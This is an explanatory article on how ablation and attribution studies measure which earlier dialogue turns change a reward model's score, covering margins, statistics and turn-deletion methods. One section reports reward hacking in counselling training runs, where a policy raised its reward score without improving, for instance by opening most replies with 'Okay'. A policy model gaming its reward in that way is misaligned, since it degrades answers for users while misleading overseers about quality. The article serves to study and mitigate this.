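# Which dialogue turns move a reward score: ablation and attribution studies

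## How a reward model scores a conversation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the reply. Developers use the score to train language models or to pick the best of several replies. The conversation may contain dozens of messages, and the score alone doesn't show which ones affected it. Ablation studies try to find out by removing or changing messages and scoring again, while attribution studies try to divide the score among the parts of the input.

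Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the problem in *Lost in the Context*. A shopper asks an assistant about laptops and mentions early on that the machine is for work and browsing, so it need not be powerful. After discussing brands and battery life, the shopper asks for a few laptops suitable for everyday office work. The candidate reply recommends three gaming laptops, and the reward model gives it 1.52. Dou and colleagues then changed only the last message, so that the shopper simply asked for a few more laptops. The score rose to 2.36, although gaming laptops were still the wrong answer because the second user message still said the machine was for work and browsing.

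The score may well have depended on the reminder in the last message and hardly at all on the earlier remark, but this one example can't establish that. Raw scores from different contexts are hard to compare, and nobody rescored the conversation without the earlier remark. A better test would score the gaming reply and a sensible office-laptop reply in the same conversation, then remove the earlier remark and score both again. If the gap between the two scores stays the same, the remark didn't affect that comparison.

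A turn is a single message in the conversation. The response is the reply being scored, and the context is everything before it, including the latest user message. The margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same context.

### From turns to one number

Software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short piece of code called a chat template joins the messages into one string and adds special markers to show where each one begins and ends and who is speaking. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback, a user asks a chatbot instructed to talk like a pirate how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, gets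 the answer six, and asks whether it is sure. The system instruction, the first question, the first answer and the follow-up are all in one sequence, so the model receives earlier turns as earlier tokens rather than as separate inputs.

The template in Lambert's example requires user and assistant messages to alternate, which complicates deleting a turn. Removing one user message leaves two assistant messages side by side. The template may reject this format, which was probably rare in the model's training data. A change in score could then come entirely from the unusual format rather than from the missing message's content.

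The response goes on the end. In the layout that Dou and colleagues use, the sequence runs: an opening token, the context, an end token, the response, another end token. The transformer computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, at every position. The reward model keeps only the one at the last position and turns it into a score with a linear layer. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the formula in its usual form:

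$$r_\theta(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ the response, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state of the last non-padding token, $\mathbf{w}$ a list of learned weights of the same length as $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$, $b$ a learned constant, and $\theta$ all the model's adjustable parameters. The layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight, sums the products, and adds $b$. The result has no upper or lower bound. *CRISP*'s two models start from ordinary language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and training adjusts the whole network along with the new layer. Training used a maximum sequence length of 2,048 tokens, so a longer chat would not fit in full.

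The score is read at the last token because that is the only position that can draw on the context and the complete response. Most current language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) relies on this property to score several responses in one pass, with a small two-layer network in place of the linear layer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks the output token by token through a response and finds that it often jumps sharply at the end-of-text token, since until then the response could still add something right or wrong. Reading the score one token early may therefore give a different number.

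Information from an early turn can reach the last token without affecting the score. The model computes the score from that token's hidden state alone, using only the component along $\mathbf{w}$, so it could represent "this person wants an office laptop" accurately and still give that information no weight.

A judge, by contrast, is a language model that has been prompted or specially trained to give its verdict or grade in words. A survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), contrasts scalar scores with critiques in natural language, such as a sentence that awards a response 3 out of 5, and notes that evaluators of either sort may grade one response at a time or compare two. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge type "generative" and the linear-layer type "discriminative". The two types overlap somewhat, because some generative models use the probability of a preference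 label as the score. *Reward Auditor* also lists a third family, which derives an implicit reward from a language model trained directly on preferences.

A scalar score can show smaller effects of removing a turn than a judge's verdict can. The score might shift by 0.03, while a verdict such as "Response 1 is better" either stays the same or flips. The judge's explanation may mention the early constraint, which is useful but doesn't prove that the constraint affected the verdict. Results about judges also don't automatically apply to reward models.

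### What the training loss asks for

Reward models learn from comparisons between replies, because most people can say which of two replies they prefer but few could say whether a reply deserves 2.1 or 2.4. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives $1/(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)})$. This is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

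Applied to a conversation, training maximises $\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{win}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{lose}}))$ on average over the preference data. The loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{win}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{lose}})\big)$$

The preferred response is $y_{\text{win}}$, the rejected one is $y_{\text{lose}}$, both answer the same context $x$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The expression inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives an 88% probability that people prefer $y_{\text{win}}$ and a loss of 0.13. A margin of −1 means the rejected response scores higher, and gives a loss of 1.31.

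The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, as long as that amount depends only on the prompt. This makes the jump from 1.52 to 2.36 in the laptop case hard to interpret.

The loss also contains no term that rewards use of the context. If $y_{\text{win}}$ would be the better piece of writing in any conversation, a model that ignores $x$ can fit that pair as well as one that reads every turn. Once the model can separate a pair by fluency or tone, the pair does little to train it to use earlier turns, because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1 - \sigma(\text{margin}))$, which is about −0.12 at a margin of 2 and −0.02 at a margin of 4.

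*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in practice. Subsets of training data in which quality depends only weakly on the context push the reward model toward neglecting it, which lowers accuracy. The paper's remedy is to add a term to the objective that ties the predicted reward to the context, given the response. There is good reason, then, to expect that some trained reward models underuse early turns, but one has to measure a particular model to find out whether it does, and for which turns.

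### Sensitivity, relevance and mechanism

Three questions about a turn are easy to confuse: whether it changes the score (sensitivity), whether it should (relevance), and how the network produces the change (mechanism). In the laptop case, the remark about work and browsing is clearly relevant, but the score may not be sensitive to it. A score that changes because of an irrelevant, chatty aside would also be a failure, but it would look like proper use of context in a study that measured only sensitivity.

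*PairPref* (2026) shows how often an answer can be sensitive to information that isn't relevant, although it tests language models' written answers rather than reward scores. The benchmark pairs a situation in which a remembered preference should guide the answer with one in which it shouldn't. Across eight models, 71.0% to 92.0% of the pairs of answers used the preference in both situations. In one example, the user likes pour-over coffee, but the situation calls for making do with what is available. The model advised skipping the urn and putting off coffee until a visit to another shop. Deleting the remembered preference would presumably change that answer, which would show that the answer depends on the preference but not that the answer is good.

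Ablation is the most direct way to measure sensitivity because it compares the score before and after part of the conversation is removed. Dou and colleagues ran a coarse version on their own reward model, removing progressively more of the context from the beginning of the conversation onward. Pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, fell only from 72.0% to 68.5% when they removed 90% of the context tokens.

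Gradients also measure sensitivity, but indirectly. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. One backward pass covers every turn, whereas deletion needs a new scoring run for each. But removing a whole message is a much larger change, so the two methods can give different results.

Attention weights are the shares that one token position gives to others when a layer mixes information. They describe only part of the model's mechanism. They show where information could have flowed, but not whether it changed the score. Dou and colleagues also mapped these weights.

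None of the three methods can determine which parts of a conversation are relevant, so a person or a substitute for one has to judge that. Dou and colleagues split longer contexts into ten equal segments, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label whether each segment mattered for judging the two responses, and checked its labels against a small hand-labelled sample. The alternative is to write the conversation oneself and include a constraint that clearly should affect the score.

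### Why an overlooked turn matters in training

The language model being trained is called the policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a loop in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. One common method samples a group of responses to the same context and subtracts the group's mean score from each score, so that responses above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely.

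Suppose the shopper's early remark doesn't affect the score. Then a reply full of gaming laptops isn't penalised for contradicting the remark. If gaming replies are also longer or more enthusiastic, and those qualities raise the score, training will push the policy towards gaming replies.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test close to the case where the reward model is given the policy's own earlier replies. The policy plays a counsellor in text conversations, and the reward model is a proprietary Bradley-Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the first runs, the policy wrote one reply to a history taken from a dataset. Its replies were also evaluated with MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a judge rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. The reward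 score climbed throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward score without getting better at the task. Among other changes, the share of replies that open with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

Replying "Okay" once is harmless, but doing it four times in a row is irritating, and a reward model can't penalize the repetition if the history never contains the policy's own words. So Baldo and colleagues let the policy continue its own conversations. A second language model played the patient, the policy wrote up to four replies, and the reward model scored each one given everything said up to that point. The reward for the whole conversation was the average of those scores. As before, MindEval improved at first and then declined while the reward score kept rising.

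A set of evolving penalties did help. Every few training steps, another language model looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to be rewarding and wrote a description of each. A judge then checked the policy's replies against the list, and each penalty that applied lowered the policy's reward by 0.5 points. With the penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in the multi-turn run too.

So access to the history did not stop the hacking, but it is harder to say why. Baldo and colleagues removed no turns, so the score may have been insensitive to the repeated openings, or the openings may have lowered it by less than something else raised it. The multi-turn set-up also spreads one reward over as many as four replies, which makes the reward a less precise measure of any single reply. The patients were simulated, and the data and the reward model are private, so outsiders can't easily run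 the missing ablation.

The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, one of which, "Context-disconnected response", covers replies that do not follow from the user message just before them. Baldo and colleagues had instructed the penalty-writing model to report only flaws in higher-scoring replies. If it did so, the reward model gave high scores to some replies that did not follow from even the latest message, let alone one from several turns earlier. Because this finding comes from a language model's reading of a few dozen replies at a time, it is better treated as a lead than as a measurement.

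## Choosing which number to compare

An ablation gives one set of scores for the full conversation and another for the shortened one. Several methods can be used to compare the two sets, and they can even give opposite directions for the effect. In an example with invented numbers, a user writes "no peanuts" in each of the first two user turns and asks for a noodle recipe in the third. Response A is a recipe without peanuts, and response B is a recipe with them. The reward model scores both responses in the full conversation, and again with both peanut statements deleted.

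| Invented numbers | Full conversation | Both statements deleted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| Score of B | 1.5 | 2.8 | +1.3 |
| Margin (A minus B) | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The margin shows that the peanut statements favor A, the peanut-free recipe, because A leads when they are included and loses its lead when they are removed. A's score alone would suggest the opposite, since it goes up without them.

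### Scores, margins, accuracy and flips

The change in raw score is the difference between one response's scores in two contexts, while the change in margin is the difference in A's lead over B. In the example, the predicted probability that people prefer A drops from 71% to 48%.

Pairwise accuracy and the flip rate (the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring response changes) need many pairs and record only which response scores higher. Accuracy can also hide flips, because a pair that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right. The drop of 3.5 percentage points that Dou and colleagues found after removing most of the context could come from flips in as few as 3.5% of pairs or as many as 59.5% (31.5% from right to wrong and 28% from wrong to right).

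Reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many pairs. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on different targets. The versions were 68.1% and 66.4% accurate but disagreed on 16% of the pairs. Retraining a model with the same settings produced about as much disagreement, 15% to 19%, so an ablation result for one trained model may not hold for another trained the same way.

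Another problem with accuracy is that the labels come from people who read the whole conversation. Once the peanut statements are gone, B may well be the better answer to what remains. A fall in accuracy after deletion therefore means that the deleted text had helped the model match the original labels, not that the model has become worse at judging the shortened conversation.

For most purposes the margin is the best starting point, since it shows changes too small to cause a flip. The predicted probability is easier to read but barely changes at the extremes. For example, a drop in margin from 5 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

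### Why a raw score can move the wrong way

Let $r(x, y)$ be a trained reward model and let $c(x)$ be any function of the context alone, such as a deduction of 0.01 for every word in the conversation. Define a second model by $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same context,

$$r'(x, A) - r'(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) - r(x, B) - c(x) = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, no amount of preference data of this kind can favour one model over the other.

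An ablation replaces the context $x$ with a shortened context $\tilde{x}$. In the second model, the change in A's raw score is

$$r'(\tilde{x}, A) - r'(x, A) = r(\tilde{x}, A) - r(x, A) + c(\tilde{x}) - c(x)$$

The last two terms can sum to any value. They don't affect the change in margin, because $c(\tilde{x})$ cancels in the margin after deletion and $c(x)$ cancels in the margin before it. Suppose the peanut model scored every response 0.8 lower in the shortened conversation. A would score 1.9 and B 2.0. A's raw score would fall by 0.5 instead of rising by 0.3, but the margin would still be −0.1.

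A trained model has some particular $c(x)$, so its raw scores do change by the measured amount, but the training comparisons did not determine what that amount should be. Regression on human ratings does constrain the score level, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, because its loss penalises departures from the ratings. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also constrain $c(x)$, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt. For an ablation study, though, those comparisons would have to cover contexts like the shortened ones.

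Score shifts between prompts can be large. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lies between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses. Three of the six models were trained by regression on ratings rather than on pairs, so regression evidently doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts.

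Prompt length may be part of the reason. Every released model tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's ratings showed no clear difference. Longer prompts may differ in other ways too, but deleting turns shortens the context, and raw scores might rise for that reason alone.

In the same study, keeping only the last user message moved the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models tested. This is weaker evidence for the use of earlier turns than it appears, because these are raw scores. Some, or conceivably all, of the movement could be a shift that would affect any response equally, and only the margins could settle how much.

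### When the raw score is the right number

Some decisions use the raw score. For example, a developer might keep every response that scores above 2.5 as training data. Response A would then fail in the full peanut conversation and pass in the shortened one, so the 0.3 rise in its raw score would be the relevant effect. Adding $c(x)$ never changes which response to a given context scores highest, but it can change which responses pass a threshold.

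Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one to keep 30% of the responses in half of HelpSteer, an earlier set of rated responses. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of six models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before using such scores for safety checks or for routing questions between models.

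The shared part of the score can carry some information about which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing it by subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This changed no rankings within a prompt, but for all six models, human ratings of the top 30% of the whole HelpSteer pool fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 helpfulness scale.

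Averages over a dialogue also depend on raw scores. Baldo and colleagues used such an average as the reward in their multi-turn counselling runs. Two sampled conversations that start from the same history share a context only for the first reply, so $c(x)$ no longer cancels after that when the optimiser compares the two means. A policy could in principle gain by steering the patient into contexts where every reply scores well. An ablation of such a reward should report raw changes alongside margins, because the policy trains on the raw average.

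### Log-odds and repeated sampling for judges

A judge that answers "A" or "B" gives no margin, but its token probabilities often provide a similar measure, the log-odds $\log (P(\text{A})/P(\text{B}))$, where $P(\text{A})$ and $P(\text{B})$ are the probabilities the judge assigns to each token just before it writes the verdict. Zang and colleagues use the log-probability of each verdict token as that response's score, so the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds. If deleting a turn lowers the probability of "A" from 99% to 90%, and "B" is the only alternative, the verdict stays the same but the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.2.

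The order of the responses can matter more to the judge's verdict than the deleted turn. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were right to average the probabilities over both orders. When they compared policies after a light round of training, one judge gave consistent verdicts across the two orders on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and another on only 8% to 12%.

When a judge explains itself before giving a verdict, the verdict's probability depends on the explanation, which varies from run to run. Repeated sampling averages over those explanations. It is also the fallback when a commercial model doesn't reveal its token probabilities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the mean of ten ratings per response from each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but 27% and 36% of pairs still tied. Ten verdicts are also too few to detect a modest effect. If a judge picks A 70% of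 the time, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a drop from seven votes to six could easily be chance.

### When a small effect is a fault

An irrelevant turn shouldn't change the margin, so a turn that has no effect doesn't necessarily show a fault in the reward model. To judge the model, we need to know whether the turn is relevant as well as how much it changes the margin.

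| | Deleting the turn changes the margin | Deleting it leaves the margin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant turn | Proper use, if the change goes the right way | Possible neglect |
| Irrelevant turn | Unwanted sensitivity | Properly ignored |

The word "possible" is needed because two turns can state the same fact, as in the peanut example. Suppose that deleting either statement alone leaves the margin at 0.9, but deleting both eliminates A's lead. Each statement then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though both are relevant and the model clearly uses the information. Shapley values, which divide credit among turns, would split the change between the two statements. Concluding that the model neglects a fact requires a test that removes every turn stating it.

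Relevance also depends on the pair of responses. If neither recipe contained peanuts, the statements would still matter to the user but wouldn't help in choosing between the recipes. A label should therefore cover the turn together with the two responses, not the turn alone.

People can supply these labels by reading the conversation and both responses, then marking the turns they needed to choose between them. A more careful design would have one group choose with the turn present and another with it removed. If the share who prefer response A changes, the turn is relevant, and the size of that change can be compared with the model's. This design needs far more readers than marking turns does, because each deletion requires a new group.

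Labelling relevant turns with a language model is cheaper than labelling them by hand. Dou and colleagues did this for the HH-RLHF preference data, and their model's labels put much of the relevant text near the end of the context. But if the labelling model and the reward model both give early turns too little weight, the labelling model will mark those turns irrelevant, and the study will treat the reward model's error as correct. A hand check should therefore include plenty of turns that the labelling model marked irrelevant.

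### Separating an effect from noise

A reward model involves no sampling, so its score for a given input hardly varies from run to run. The score varies more with the wording of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under three paraphrases of each prompt, and in seven reward models the rewording accounted for 1% to 5% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If deleting a turn moves a raw score by less than this, rewording the prompt might have moved it as much. Margins need a separate check, because part of a paraphrase's effect may be common to both responses and cancel out.

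Studies should use paired comparisons, which compare each pair's margin after deletion with the same pair's margin before it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study has 400 pairs whose margins have a standard deviation of 2, and that deletion lowers the average margin by 0.1. If the study treats the two sets of margins as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, which is larger than the effect. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 0.025, and the same effect is four standard errors from zero.

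Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes gives an effect size called Cohen's d, here 0.2. Unlike a p-value, d doesn't look stronger just because the study has more data. But it can be huge when a change is tiny and very consistent. If nearly every margin falls by about 0.01, for example, hardly any decisions change, so it helps to report the average change in margin alongside d.

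Testing every turn in a long conversation also raises the risk of false alarms. With twenty turns that have no effect, and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/L$, and accepts the first $k$ results. With twenty turns, a lone result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but if ten turns have p-values of 0.025 or less, all ten are accepted.

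### Reward Auditor

Reward Auditor, a framework by Zang and colleagues, computes the predicted probability of the preferred response in each preference pair before and after altering the input, then takes the difference. The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero, and the alternative is that the alteration lowers the probability.

The test assumes that if an alteration has no systematic effect, a drop of a given size is as likely as a rise of the same size. The program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and recomputes the t-statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) each time. If 4 of 999 random versions match or exceed the real statistic, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$. The differences often did not follow a normal distribution, and this test does not require them to. Zang and colleagues combine the p-value with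 Cohen's d and call a model unsuitable only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the user sets.

To handle many tests, Reward Auditor uses a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that gives each test its own threshold, with looser thresholds where an effect seems more likely beforehand. A study of dialogue turns could group user and assistant turns this way. Reward Auditor tests only for drops in confidence, but a study of turns should test in both directions because deleting a turn can raise or lower a margin.

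Zang and colleagues audited 26 models, including judges, under ten alterations. Five made superficial changes to the prompt, such as typing errors or odd spacing, and five changed the responses, for example by translating them. None deleted an earlier turn. A meaningless web link after the user's instruction should have no effect, but on the chat portion of the RM-Bench benchmark it significantly lowered confidence in 13 of the 26 models, with effect sizes of up to 0.53. Translating the responses lowered confidence in 22 models. The alterations affected maths and code much less than chat and safety.

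Zang and colleagues also checked whether their risk measure predicts the results of training. For each of ten reward models, they trained one policy on clean inputs and another on altered ones, and GPT-5 judged which policy gave better answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's measured risk and the altered policy's win rate was −0.88. The correlation between the change in pairwise accuracy and that win rate was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. This supports measuring margins or probabilities rather than accuracy alone. But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation, so −0.88 is probably an overestimate of its strength.

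## Deleting and masking earlier turns

Once researchers have chosen the margin as the measure, they must decide how to remove a turn. Such tests predate today's reward models. In 2019 and 2020, researchers altered the histories given to dialogue models, and by 2023 others were deleting parts of a turn to see how its quality score changed.

Every method of removing a turn's content also changes something else. Deletion shortens the conversation and shifts later tokens to earlier positions. It may also leave two messages in a row from one speaker, or a later message that refers to deleted text. Any of these changes could move the margin, so a study needs to control for them.

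### Six ways to remove a turn

Suppose a user planning a day in Lisbon mentions in her first message that her father uses a wheelchair. The assistant suggests three museums, the user asks which one opens on Mondays, the assistant says the second one does, and the user asks how to get there. The reward model scores reply A, which gives a step-free route, and reply B, which gives a shorter route with a long flight of stairs. A should score higher because of the first message.

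| Procedure | What else changes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one turn | Length, later positions, speaker alternation, references to the turn | Drop an irrelevant turn of similar length by the same speaker |
| Drop a user message and the reply to it | Length, later positions, references; two turns' content goes at once | Drop an irrelevant pair; compare overlapping pairs |
| Cut from the start | Length, positions, references; may split a message; the oldest text always goes first | Cut the same amount elsewhere; give people the same cuts |
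| Keep only the last k turns | The same, except that messages stay whole | Keep the latest message and k − 1 irrelevant turns |
| Substitute a neutral placeholder | The placeholder is new text; length and positions, unless padded; references | Put the same placeholder in an irrelevant turn; vary its wording |
| Block attention to the turn | Other tokens get larger attention shares; references | Block an irrelevant turn of the same length |

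Most of these controls are matched controls, which do the same thing to an irrelevant turn of the same size and speaker. Let $m$ be the margin in the full conversation, $m_{-t}$ the margin without the target turn, and $m_{-c}$ the margin without the control turn. The effect of the target turn beyond the effect of deletion itself is

$$(m - m_{-t}) - (m - m_{-c}) = m_{-c} - m_{-t}$$

The full conversation's margin cancels out, which leaves a comparison between the two shortened conversations. If the margin is 0.9 in full, 0.8 without the control turn and −0.1 without the wheelchair message, then deleting the message lowers the margin by 1.0, but 0.1 of that comes from deleting any turn. A single control turn may affect the margin in an unusual way, so it's better to average over several. If a short conversation has no irrelevant turn, one can add small talk to every conversation beforehand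 and use that as the control.

Deleting a user message together with its reply keeps the speakers alternating, but then either turn could be responsible for the change. Deleting overlapping pairs helps show which one is. In the Lisbon conversation, one deletion could remove the wheelchair message and the list of museums, and another the list and the question about Mondays. If only the first deletion lowers the margin, the wheelchair message is probably the reason.

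The first of those deletions also removes any mention of the museums, so the user's question about which of "them" opens on Mondays no longer makes sense. A matched control doesn't fix this unless a later message also refers back to the control turn. The simplest solution is to have someone mark such references and analyse the conversations containing them separately.

Formatting errors can matter as much as content. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced prompts with random ones, scores dropped sharply. Leaving out the end-of-sequence marker shrank that drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one, while leaving out the start marker changed it by at most 0.12. Deleting the message from the list and rerunning the chat template is therefore safer than cutting tokens out of the finished string.

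Cutting turns from the start and keeping only the last k turns both make the result depend on the order of removal. In the peanut example, removing the first statement changes nothing, because the second is still there. Removing the second then eliminates the whole effect, so the second statement gets all the credit for a fact that appears in both.

Replacing a turn with a placeholder such as "Message removed" keeps the speakers alternating, and padding the placeholder to the turn's original length keeps later tokens in their original positions. But the placeholder may also affect the score. "Message removed" could suggest that a moderator deleted the message, and replacing a list of museums with "OK" makes the assistant look unhelpful.

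Blocking attention to a turn stops later tokens from attending to it but leaves the text in place, so no token changes position. The block has to cover every later position in every layer. If it covers only the last token, information from the blocked turn can still reach that token through tokens in later turns, which have attended to the blocked turn. Attention weights sum to 1, so blocking one turn also raises the weights on the remaining tokens. This may be especially disruptive if the turn contains an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. The first token is often a sink, so it should stay visible.

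None of the six procedures removes information from the deleted turn that was repeated or reflected in later turns. If the assistant had added that the second museum has a ramp, the remaining text would still contain a hint of the wheelchair. Each procedure therefore measures the turn's effect given everything that came after it.

### Cutting HH-RLHF contexts from the start

Dou and colleagues used the third procedure for the coarse ablation described in the first section, which they ran on their own reward model. They had trained the model in the ordinary way, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for one epoch on the 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested it on the validation pairs. They describe the removal both as discarding and as masking, so they may have either deleted the text or blocked attention to it.

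Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Context removed | Pairwise accuracy | Points above chance | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 22.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 71.88% | 21.9 | 99% |
| 90% | 68.48% | 18.5 | 84% |
| 97% | 61.84% | 11.8 | 54% |

Removing half the context lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, which is not a detectable difference. Even with all 8,500 validation and test pairs in HH-RLHF, an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about half a point, four times the size of the drop.

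Dou and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut in training and often relies mostly on the response. They may well be right, but the cut can't establish this because it removes the latest request last.

In the laptop conversation, the last message is eleven words long. If a context has 300 tokens, a 90% cut leaves 30, which is enough for a message like that, while a 97% cut leaves only nine. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points between the 50% and 90% cuts and by 6.6 points between the 90% and 97% cuts, so about two-thirds of the total loss came from removing that last 7% of the context. The model seems to read the latest request and use little before it. If it ignored the context entirely, the last cut would not have lowered its accuracy.

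A good grader might do much the same on this dataset. Much of the text that GPT-4o labelled relevant is near the end of the context. If the last message contains everything needed to choose between two replies, losing the rest shouldn't reduce accuracy. A rude or dangerous reply is also often recognisable with no context at all, which probably helps with the harmlessness pairs in particular. So even the 54% that remains after the largest cut doesn't show bad grading.

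Dou and colleagues don't report how people or a strong judge would do under the same cuts, which is the most important missing control. Suppose people matched the original labels 75% of the time with the full context. If they fell to 71% after the 90% cut, the reward model's loss of 3.5 points would be normal. If they fell to 60%, the model would be using a shortcut, getting its accuracy from cues that people don't use.

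It would also help to repeat the test on conversations whose relevant turn comes early, which the GPT-4o labels could identify. The test could compare the margin after removing only the relevant segment with the margin after removing an irrelevant segment of the same length as a control. A small difference would be evidence of neglect.

A check that takes less work is to train a second reward model on contexts with the earlier turns already removed. If it did as well as the first on HH-RLHF, then earlier turns would add little to what a model can learn from that dataset, and any failure to use them would be due more to the data than to how the model processes context.

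For now, the better evidence that this model neglects context comes from experiments that edit the context. When a new scenario reversed which response was right, the model kept the same preference in 81% of cases.

### Removing or swapping the whole prompt

Other studies remove the entire prompt or replace it with another one. This tests whether a reward model uses anything besides the response, but it can't show which earlier turn matters.

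In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for mathematics. These models learned from right and wrong solutions rather than from preferences, and they estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Three are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step. The fourth scores only the finished solution.

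In one test, a language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked the best. Xu and colleagues repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with the questions shuffled so that each solution was paired with the wrong question. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers over four sets of maths problems.

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
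|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Llama models are more informative because selection helps them much more. Without the question, they kept 71% and 77% of the improvement. The Skywork models kept 89% and 61%, but their full improvement was only about two points, so these percentages could easily change on another run.

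Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the models judge whether a solution is coherent and depend little on the question. The last column makes that hard to accept as it stands, because a model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions in all three conditions. With the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection at all, and the larger Skywork model lost its whole advantage.

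A simpler explanation is that a worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the question, such as the quantities and what it is solving for. Removing the question is then like deleting one of the two peanut statements, since most of the information is still in the conversation. Swapping the question instead creates a conflict with the solution, which changes the scores. The same could happen in a chat if a reply begins "since your father uses a wheelchair". The reply repeats the fact from the first message, so deleting only that message would understate how much the model uses the fact.

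Xu and colleagues also measured the change in raw score, using 32 solutions per question and the smaller Skywork model. Removing the question generally changed the score least, shuffling the questions changed it more, and altering the numbers in the question changed it most. Raw changes are easier to interpret here than for a Bradley-Terry model, because the score is an estimated probability. But none of these tests used dialogue, and a maths solution probably restates its question more fully than a chat reply restates the conversation history.

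For chat models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response in HelpSteer2 under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. The random prompts lowered the average score by 1.09 standard deviations in one of the six main models and by 3.16 to 3.65 in the other five. For 88% to 99% of responses, the score was higher under the response's own prompt than under all four random ones, compared with 20% by chance.

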